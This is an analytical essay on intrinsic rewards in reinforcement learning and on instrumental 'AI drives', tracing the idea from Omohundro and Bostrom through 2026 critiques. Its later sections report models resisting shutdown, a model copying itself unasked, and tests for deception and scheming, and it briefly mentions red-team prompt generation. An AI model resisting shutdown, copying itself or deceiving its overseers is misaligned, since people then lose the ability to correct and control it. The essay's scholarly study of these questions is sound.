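Across all 60 games, the bonuses raised scores in a few and lowered them by about as much in others. When a game gives points regularly, a bonus can distract the agent from scoring them. Ali Taïga and colleagues also tuned the bonuses on different games and trained some agents for a billion frames, but neither change altered the conclusion. Only Noisy Networks improved scores across the whole collection. It uses no bonus and instead adds adjustable random variation to the agent's network.

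These results resemble the history of the exploratory drive, in which psychologists had each built a drive around one piece of apparatus. Researchers had usually tuned their bonuses on *Montezuma's Revenge*, and the benefit mostly disappeared in other games. The comparison of bonuses was not entirely fair to random network distillation, because it left out other techniques that were critical to that method's original score, as Ali Taïga and colleagues acknowledged in the 2019 version of the study. Their results also come from agents of that period. Some games had already stopped being difficult once Rainbow replaced a weaker agent, so whether a bonus helps may depend on the agent.

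Researchers have since tried similar bonuses with language models. In 2024 Zhang-Wei Hong and colleagues trained one model to write prompts that provoke harmful answers from another. A model rewarded only for success tends to repeat the few prompts that work, so they added a reward for prompts unlike its earlier ones and obtained a more varied collection. In 2025 Runpeng Dai and colleagues gave a model extra reward while it learned to solve mathematical problems. One part of the bonus was larger for answers to which the model had assigned a low probability, and another was larger when several estimates of an answer's value disagreed. They reported a gain of about three points on competition problems, which is modest and covers only one kind of task. Ali Taïga's results are a good reason to test such bonuses on others.

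A game score is also a narrow test of White's idea that play prepares an animal for needs it does not yet have. Baldassarre describes a better test, which a robotics competition adopted. A robot first spends time with some objects without being given a goal or task reward. The experimenters then set it tasks with the same objects and measure how well it does. An intrinsic reward passes if it produces skills that are useful later, even if the robot achieves nothing useful while playing.

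### Eighteen definitions of surprise

The names of intrinsic rewards do not correspond neatly to different quantities. *A taxonomy of surprise definitions* (Modirshanechi, Brea and Gerstner, 2022) lists 18 mathematical definitions of surprise alone and sorts them into four groups. One group measures the mismatch between a prediction and an observation, and another measures the probability that the environment has changed. A third takes account of how confident the observer was, and the fourth measures how much an observation changes the observer's beliefs.

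Two coins show why the choice matters. A person knows that one coin is fair and that the other has either two heads or two tails, but not which. She tosses each once, and both come up heads. Each result had a probability of 0.5, so each carries 1 bit of surprise in Shannon's sense. She has learned nothing about the fair coin, but she has removed 1 bit of uncertainty about the other. An agent rewarded for the mismatch between prediction and result would have the noisy-television problem again and toss the fair coin for ever, while one rewarded for the change in its beliefs would toss the trick coin once and stop.

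Modirshanechi and colleagues prove that, in other conditions, some of the definitions are indistinguishable. Experimenters cannot learn from behaviour in those conditions which kind of surprise motivates a person, but they can use the proofs to avoid such experiments.

Other boundaries are less clear. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) compares visit counts with optimism, in which the agent starts by overestimating the value of everything it has not tried, then tries things until experience corrects its estimates. The survey concludes that the two approaches are often hard to tell apart, although only visit counts explicitly reward novelty.

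### Exploring for the sake of the task

An agent may have a reason to explore even without an intrinsic reward. Suppose it chooses between two options in each round. The safe option always gives a reward of 0.5. The unknown option has a 0.4 probability of always giving 1 and a 0.6 probability of always giving 0, and the agent can find out which by trying it once.

If there is only one round left, the agent should take the safe option, because the unknown one is worth 0.4 on average. If there are ten rounds, it should try the unknown option first. With probability 0.4 it finds that the option pays and collects 10. With probability 0.6 it gets nothing in the first round, returns to the safe option and collects 4.5 in the other nine:

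0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 4.5 = 6.7

Ten rounds of the safe option pay only 5. The agent explores because what it learns is useful later, and no part of its reward is for novelty. Even with two rounds left, trying the unknown option is worth 1.1, compared with 1 for the safe option. A novelty bonus of 0.2 would not change the agent's first choice in either case. In the last round, however, it would raise the apparent value of an untried option to 0.6 and make the agent choose wrongly.

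David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton defended a much broader version of this idea in their 2021 paper *Reward is enough*. They proposed that abilities associated with intelligence, such as perception, knowledge and language, can arise from maximising reward in a sufficiently rich environment. A squirrel seeking food, for example, needs to recognise nuts, remember where it buried them and take other squirrels into account. On this view, a designer does not have to add a separate goal for each ability, and exploration too could develop because it helps with the task.

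This is easy in the two-option example because the agent knows the probabilities and can calculate the value of a try. In *Montezuma's Revenge* it would have to consider an enormous number of action sequences without knowing which lead to points. A bonus that takes little computation may then substitute for a calculation the agent cannot carry out. Silver and his colleagues did not guarantee that an agent would learn from reward alone in a reasonable time, so their proposal does not show that bonuses are unnecessary in practice.

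In *Where do rewards come from?* (2009), Singh, Richard Lewis and Barto suggested a way to choose an agent's rewards. They separated the designer's aim, which they called fitness, from the reward the agent learns from. They then tried many reward functions and chose the one whose agents achieved the highest fitness.

In one experiment, fitness depended only on how much the agent ate. Food appeared in boxes, but in one version the boxes stayed empty until the second half of the agent's life. The agents that ate most were those whose reward function also gave reward for opening boxes. They practised while the boxes were empty, so they already had the skill when food appeared.

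Harlow would have called this a manipulation drive, and White might have cited it as a case of leisurely learning that proves useful later. The experimenters, though, kept the reward for opening boxes only because it increased the amount of food the agents ate. They could test this because they had defined fitness and could simulate many lives. *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* argues similarly that, in evolution, curiosity brings no immediate advantage but leads to skills that are advantageous. We can seldom test this so directly in real animals.

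### What the formulas leave out of curiosity

Unlike a monkey's curiosity drive, an artificial agent's bonus can be read in its program, so citing it as a cause is not circular. For example, some of Burda's agents in *Montezuma's Revenge* kept jumping back and forth over a moving skull once they had collected the points they knew how to get. Burda's group had the bonus formula, so they could explain that narrow escapes still earned a bonus because they were rare. An observer without the formula might have proposed a drive for danger.

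This advantage applies only to the agent. If a program with a novelty bonus explores a maze as a rat does, this shows that such a bonus could produce the behaviour, but the rat may be doing something else. Psychologists argued for years about whether curiosity is a primary drive. Sun, Qian and Miao (2022), in *From Psychological Curiosity to Artificial Curiosity*, assume that it is, "for simplicity". The assumption is reasonable for engineers, who can build an agent however they like, but it is not evidence about animals.

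A reward's name can also suggest more than its formula contains. In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained of "wishful mnemonics", names such as UNDERSTAND that programmers give to parts of a program before showing that the names fit. He suggested trying a meaningless name and seeing whether anyone was still impressed. If we call Pathak's module a squared-error bonus, we have to ask which features of curiosity it reproduces.

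In *Knowledge and surprise*, Nagel (2023) explains that to call an animal curious is to say that it wants knowledge for its own sake. A reward for prediction error does not fit this description well, because an agent gets the most reward where its predictions are worst and less as it learns. A reward for learning progress fits better. Visit counts and empowerment do not measure the agent's knowledge, and Baldassarre separates both from the intrinsic motivations that do.

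Ady and colleagues asked what a machine would need to show curiosity about something in particular. A reader who wonders how a stain got on a wall looks for the answer, stops when she finds it, and may later return to the bookshop because she expects other books to raise good questions. An agent with a novelty bonus moves towards whatever earns the most reward, without looking for any particular piece of information. Ady and colleagues argue that existing methods would not produce all of the reader's behaviour, and they built a simple agent that shows more of it.

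"Intrinsic" can mislead in the same way. In *Intrinsically motivated reinforcement learning for human-robot interaction in the real-world*, Qureshi, Nakamura and colleagues (2018) trained a robot to greet people without directly rewarding success. Its reward depended on how its predictions compared with what happened, and it made more human-like choices than a robot that did receive direct rewards. But the researchers had chosen the events it tried to predict (handshakes, eye contact and smiles), so the supposedly intrinsic reward already contained much of the task. By Oudeyer and Kaplan's definition, this reward would hardly count as intrinsic, since it depended on what those events mean to people.

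## Lists of instrumental "AI drives", 2007 to 2026

A designer who wants an agent to explore can program it with a reward for novelty. In 2007 the American computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that capable AI systems would pursue things nobody had designed them to pursue, because these would help them achieve whatever goals they had. He called these tendencies "drives", and AI safety researchers have been listing them ever since.

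AI drives are instrumental tendencies, not drives in the psychological sense. An agent with such a tendency pursues something because it helps with many different final goals, which are things an agent wants for their own sake. For example, most people want money, though their final goals differ widely, and nobody would explain this by a bodily need for money.

### Omohundro's lists

*The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (Omohundro, 2007) named four drives: efficiency, self-preservation, resource acquisition and creativity. Creativity would lead a system to develop new concepts, theorems and devices. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008), a better-known paper, divided the list differently and did not list creativity separately. It defined drives as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted".

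Omohundro's usual example was a robot whose only goal was to win chess games. The table draws mainly on a talk he gave in 2008, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009).

| Tendency | Why it would help the chess robot |
|---|---|
| Improving itself | A better algorithm helps in every later game |
| Becoming rational | Inconsistent preferences waste time and energy |
| Preserving its goals | If it came to prefer another game, it would play less chess |
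| Protecting its measure of success | A false count of its wins does not win any games |
| Protecting itself | It cannot play if someone unplugs it |
| Acquiring resources | More computing power lets it search more moves |

The argument for rationality comes from economics. Suppose an agent prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. It could travel round the three cities forever, spending money on each trip and never ending up better off by its own standards. Omohundro thought that an agent that could rewrite its own program would look for such inconsistencies and remove them.

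Whether the robot protects its measure of success depends on what its goal is. If its designers told it to make the number in its win counter as large as possible, it could change the number and stop playing. Omohundro compared this to the rats that pressed a lever to stimulate their own brains. A robot whose goal is to win real games has no reason to change the counter.

In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), Omohundro sorted the tendencies into four groups: self-protection, resource acquisition, efficiency and self-improvement. Within these groups he named narrower ones, including "an exploration drive" to search for resources. In a summary of related work, he listed six drives, with replication and goal preservation as separate entries.

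Omohundro's lists differ in length because he grouped the same consequences in different ways. Harlow's manipulation drive was a new cause of behaviour, whereas Omohundro's separate entry for replication was another consequence of a cause he had already assumed, that an agent chooses whatever best serves its goal. A long list is therefore less of a problem for Omohundro than it was for Harlow, but every entry on it depends on that assumption.

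Omohundro compared his drives to those of people and animals because both are tendencies that take effect unless something opposes them. That description is broad enough to cover a falling stone as well as hunger. Hunger was useful to psychologists because they could increase it by withholding food, and the comparison leaves this out. Omohundro's argument does not imply that a chess robot's tendency to protect itself grows stronger the longer it goes without doing so.

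### Bostrom's five values

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford, avoided the word "drive" for a similar reason. He thought it suggested an urge that a person feels and may resist by willpower. He pointed out that nobody says people have a drive to fill in their tax returns, though doing so helps most of them avoid trouble that would interfere with their other goals. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) instead lists five "convergent" instrumental values, things that would make an agent more likely to achieve its goal across a wide range of goals and situations.

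The first is self-preservation. An agent with a goal for the future can usually do more to achieve it by continuing to exist. Bostrom did not think every agent would have this reason to survive, or that an agent would need to value its own life to have it. A program that can make exact copies of itself may have little reason to preserve any particular copy.

He thought such a program would often have more reason to preserve its final goals, his second value, because a copy with different goals would no longer work toward the original ones. But he gave exceptions. An agent might change its goals so that others could trust it to keep a bargain, or delete part of a goal that takes up too much storage and will probably never matter. People sometimes change their goals knowingly, as when someone decides to have a child and expects to come to love it for its own sake.

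The third value is cognitive enhancement, which includes gathering information. In the standard formula, which Bostrom describes:

value of information = expected result of deciding with it − expected result of deciding without it

Under this formula, information has no value if it would not change any decision. In the earlier example of an agent with ten rounds to play, trying the unknown option raised the expected reward from 5 to 6.7, and this gain was the agent's only reason to explore. Bostrom likewise did not expect agents to want every kind of knowledge or intelligence. He cited the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, then attaches itself permanently and digests part of its own brain.

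Technological perfection and resource acquisition complete the list. An agent can do more if it has better technology for using its materials, or more materials to use. Bostrom argued that even a modest goal might give an agent a use for unlimited resources. For example, an agent that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips could use extra resources to keep recounting them, making success slightly more certain each time. But this holds only if it can get and use those resources without giving up anything it cares about. Bostrom also allowed that an agent with poor technology, or with competitors as powerful as itself, might not find it worthwhile to acquire more resources.

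### Curiosity, manipulation and competence as means

Three of these tendencies resemble the motives that psychologists added around 1950. Gathering information resembles curiosity, acquiring resources has something in common with manipulation, and self-improvement resembles White's motive for competence. The similarity is closest for competence. White thought play was useful because it gave children skills before they needed them, and Omohundro thought a machine would improve itself because better algorithms would help it in future.

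The two motives differ in what satisfies them. White's baby enjoys making a noise with a rattle and does not know that the skill will be useful. Omohundro's robot would improve itself because it had calculated that this would win more games. If it did not expect to play again, it would have no reason to improve, while the baby would presumably go on shaking the rattle.

Harlow's and Butler's monkeys differ from Bostrom's agents in the same way. Harlow's monkeys took a puzzle apart and gained nothing they could use, and Butler's looked out on a laboratory where they had nothing to decide. Almost any view might prove useful, so that possibility doesn't show that the monkeys looked for instrumental reasons. A purely instrumental explorer should lose interest once it has good reason to think that nothing it finds will affect its decisions, whereas an agent with a novelty bonus should keep exploring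 as long as there is something new.

### Merging and dividing the list

Later writers shortened the list by grouping most of it under power. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, explains that an agent has some power to achieve its goals while it exists and none afterwards, and that resources, information and intelligence add to that power. White had used effectance in the same way, to replace a list of separate drives. "Power" is nearly as broad as "effectance", so the claim that agents will seek power means little until someone defines the word.

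Other researchers divided the list into behaviours they could test. *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer*, by Yufei He and colleagues (2025), introduced tests for instrumental goals in language models, including copying themselves, avoiding shutdown and deceiving people. The researchers gave models written tasks and labelled each response by whether it showed the behaviour being tested. They compared models trained mainly through reinforcement learning to reach correct answers with models trained mainly on people's ratings, and expected to find more instrumental goals in the first group. In one case, a model asked to make money began copying itself without being asked to.

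This case fits Omohundro's argument, since more copies could earn more money. But some of the categories were chosen for a different reason. Bostrom included resources because they help with most goals, whereas researchers test for deception largely because it would be dangerous. Deception helps only when someone would otherwise get in the way. A model that deceives people in a written scenario may be doing so because it helps with the task, or because it is continuing the story in the way it predicts is most likely. To separate these explanations, an experimenter could change the scenario so that deception no longer helped with the task and see whether the model stopped.

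In 2026 Jakub Hoscilowicz used the same tests to see how much a short instruction could change the results. One version of the Qwen3 model showed instrumental behaviour in about 82 per cent of cases when the instruction encouraged it and about 3 per cent when the instruction discouraged it. Omohundro had said only that these tendencies would be present unless something counteracted them, so the result does not contradict him. But the score depends too much on the instruction to be a good measure of a fixed property of the model, and the behaviour is much easier to suppress than a starving rat's interest in food.

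### Would an agent pursue whatever helps it?

Psychologists proposed a manipulation drive after they saw monkeys manipulate things. Omohundro and Bostrom listed self-preservation before there was much AI behaviour to explain, because they argued that it would help with most goals. Their reasoning is therefore not circular, but the lists depend on that argument being sound.

The argument does not show that an agent will do what would help it. In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow observes that being a billionaire would help him with his goals, but that he is not at all likely to try to become one, because it would take too much of his time and he would probably fail. He adds that being able to dance the Macarena would also be useful if he could gain the ability without giving anything up, and that nobody concludes from this that advanced robots will dance. His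 joke resembles Holt's about the thumb-twiddling instinct, but his point is different. He accepts that dancing would be useful whether or not anyone is seen to dance, but its usefulness isn't enough to predict that anyone will.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, adds that agents usually have more than one goal. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. He also distinguishes pursuing some power from pursuing enough to disempower humanity. Most people want to be paid for their work, but very few want to rule the world. So an argument that agents will want resources does not show how much they will want or what they will do to get them.

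### Gallow's agent with random desires

Gallow tested Bostrom's list by imagining a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires we know nothing about. He represented her desires by giving each way the world could turn out a random value, then worked out which choices those values would make rational.

If Sia's desires are truly random and she faces a single choice between two actions, with nothing to decide afterwards, she is as likely to prefer one as the other. This is true even if one action keeps her alive and the other destroys her, because she is as likely to prefer a world without her as a world with her in it.

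The result changes when she has further choices to make. Suppose there are five prizes, one available each day, and the game ends when she takes one. If her liking for each prize is an independent draw from the same distribution, the first has a one-in-five chance of being her favourite, so she should take it with probability 0.2 and wait with probability 0.8. Waiting leaves her four prizes to choose from, and she does not need to want any particular one of them.

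Preserving her desires has a similar advantage. Suppose Sia will later choose between A and B, but can first change her desires so that she is certain to choose A. There are three possible outcomes: she changes her desires and gets A, keeps them and gets A, or keeps them and gets B. Two of the three involve keeping her desires, so if each outcome is equally likely to be the one she values most, she has a two-thirds chance of keeping them.

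Gallow found one more bias, towards actions that leave less to chance, but none in general towards survival, self-improvement, technology or resources. He warns against treating a preference for further choices as a preference for staying alive. Suppose Sia can either take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette. If she survives a round, she gets the same choice again. Other things being equal, if her desires are random, she is more likely to play, because playing can lead to more choices.

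One objection is that these decisions involve little like acquiring resources or improving oneself, and that the proof about single choices doesn't address why an agent would prepare for later ones. Gallow replied that he was trying to prove things about every decision Sia could face, not about a particular model. This is a good answer if the question is whether rationality alone makes agents seek resources. But if resources leave more options open in most decisions that real agents face, his own result about later choices gives those agents a reason to seek them. The proof doesn't settle whether resources have this effect, which is an empirical question.

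Gallow's model also gives Sia random desires, so knowing that she likes a world with ten paperclips doesn't help us predict whether she would like one with eleven. Real goals tend to give similar values to similar outcomes, and developers do not choose goals at random. This weakens the model, but it equally weakens any claim about what "most goals" would make an agent do.

### Tarsney's partial defence

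Tarsney partly defends the claim that power is a convergent goal. He treats an agent as more powerful when it can bring about a wider range of outcomes, or of probabilities for those outcomes. If one option lets an agent do everything another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose the first. Unlike Gallow's Sia, Tarsney's agents care only about final outcomes, not how they reach them. He argues that letting them dislike seeking power might make little difference, since someone who knows nothing about their preferences should think them equally likely to enjoy it.

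But many pairs of options give an agent different kinds of power, neither of which includes the other. Suppose there are four possible outcomes, and one option lets the agent rule out any one of them, leaving each of the others with a probability of 1/3. The other option lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the rest. An agent that is happy with every outcome except one should choose the first option, because the second leaves a 1/6 chance of the outcome it wants to avoid. An agent that wants only one outcome should choose the second, which gives it a 1/2 chance of success instead of 1/3.

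Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of options by power can avoid this problem. To predict what an agent will do, we often need to know something about its goals, which the list was supposed to make unnecessary. The ranking is more useful if an agent has a good chance of gaining almost absolute power, because being able to bring about nearly anything is attractive whatever the agent wants. Tarsney thinks we may learn relatively little from instrumental convergence about an agent that is one of many with similar strength.

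Gallow kept goal preservation on the list, but Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025) that rationality does not require it. An agent is irrational in the relevant sense if it fails to take the means to a goal it has. An agent that gives up a goal no longer has it, so it is not failing in this way. This seems right for an agent that stops wanting something. It is less convincing for an agent that wants to win at chess and has to decide today whether to let someone change that goal tomorrow. It still has the goal when it decides, and agreeing to the change will make it win fewer games.

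### A survival drive?

In 2025 Palisade Research, an American group that studies the risks of AI, reported that some language models interfered with attempts to shut them down before they had finished a simple task. In October the *Guardian* reported the group's suggestion that models might be developing a "survival drive". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told the newspaper that he would expect such a drive by default, since surviving helps with many goals a model might have.

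Adler's reasoning is the same as Omohundro's. It shows only that a certain kind of agent would have a reason to resist being shut down, not that a model which resists does so for that reason. Similarly, the usefulness of exploring does not show why a rat explores.

An earlier experiment with a much simpler agent illustrates the problem. Thorstad describes a program that had learned to open chests with keys. When researchers put it in surroundings with plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. Training had made keys a goal in themselves, through something like secondary reinforcement. Because keys are a resource, an observer might have mistaken this behavior for an instrumental tendency to acquire resources.

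In July 2025, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind proposed a simpler explanation of Palisade's early results. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, they pointed out that the models had instructions both to finish the task and to allow the shutdown, and that it was unclear which mattered more. They read a model's written reasoning and found that it was about completing the task, not about staying alive. When they told the models explicitly that allowing the shutdown took priority, the resistance disappeared.

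This is good evidence against a motive to survive at any cost in the tested models. A model with such a motive should have kept resisting when the instruction became clearer. It is weaker evidence against Omohundro's argument, in which the robot resists for the sake of its task. If a model's goal is to do what its user wants, a clearer instruction changes which action serves that goal and removes the instrumental reason to keep running.

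Palisade's researchers responded by testing clearer instructions themselves. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish reported that several models still sometimes interfered with shutdown, even when explicitly told not to. They concluded that ambiguous instructions could not fully explain the behavior. They also found that models resisted more often when told that they would never run again after the shutdown.

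We would expect that last result from a survival drive, but it has other explanations. The sentence makes the shutdown sound like a death, and models learn from many stories in which machines fight for their lives. It would help to compare shutdowns that prevent a model from finishing its task with shutdowns that come after it has finished. A model that resists shutdown only to complete its task should resist the first kind and ignore the second. If it resists both equally, the task doesn't explain the resistance, though the stories still might.

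The disagreement resembles the one between Harlow and Brown over Butler's monkeys. But researchers can rewrite a model's instructions and repeat the test hundreds of times in an afternoon, so they can rule out rival explanations much faster than Butler could.

### The lesson of the signing apes

In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute compared research on AI "scheming" with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach sign language to apes. A model that schemes secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend. The chimpanzee Washoe signed "water" and "bird" on seeing a swan. Her trainers took this for a new compound word, but she may have been naming the water and then the bird. When Herbert Terrace studied recordings of his own chimpanzee, Nim, he found that many of Nim's signs copied what his teachers had just signed.

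Summerfield and colleagues see three of the same faults in research on scheming. Researchers rely too much on striking anecdotes, attribute human traits too readily, and lack a clear theory of what they are looking for. The first two criticisms apply well to a headline about a survival drive. The third applies less well to self-preservation, for which Omohundro and Bostrom had a theory. But researchers have seldom tested its distinctive prediction that self-preservation should depend on whether it helps the agent achieve its goal.

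A model's written reasoning can help show why it acted, because it is evidence other than the act itself. Suppose a model copies itself to a second computer after writing that two copies would finish the work sooner. An observer then has some reason to think that it was pursuing its task and not its own survival. Harlow had no such evidence from his monkeys. But the inference depends on whether the written reasoning reflects what actually produced the behaviour, and people also give sincere but mistaken reasons for their actions.

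### Three questions for AI drives

To qualify for these lists, a tendency has to help with a wide range of goals. This is a clearer rule than Harlow or Montgomery had. It would exclude an urge to handle puzzles that are of no further use, and curiosity about facts that could never affect a decision. But the rule is still broad. Money, friends and a good reputation all help with many goals, so someone has to decide how many goals are enough and which drawbacks to count.

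In principle, an experimenter can measure the motive separately from the behaviour, and more easily than for curiosity. The experimenter can give an agent a goal, vary whether staying switched on or getting more resources helps achieve it, and predict the agent's choice in advance. This would be like varying how long a rat goes without food. But it works only if the agent has the goal the experimenter thinks it has, and the program that preferred keys to chests shows how that assumption can fail. Omohundro's original argument was not circular, but someone who sees a model resist shutdown, infers a survival drive and then uses that drive to explain the resistance is repeating the circular explanations of the 1950s.

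So far, only philosophers have argued for removing entries from the list. Gallow would remove most of Bostrom's values, and Southan, Ward and Semler would remove one that Gallow kept. It is harder to say what behaviour would count against an entry. *AI prediction case study 5* suggests using people as a test, since the argument is supposed to apply to intelligent agents with almost any goals. People seldom try to become more rational, and some deliberately avoid it. A defender can answer that people are not consistent enough for the argument to apply to them, or that something else counteracts the tendency. Psychologists gave an answer like the second when they said that fear had overcome a chimpanzee's curiosity. Such an answer is reasonable if there is separate evidence of the opposing influence. Developers of a language model may be able to provide that evidence by training two copies,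 only one of which is taught to accept being shut down, and comparing their behaviour.
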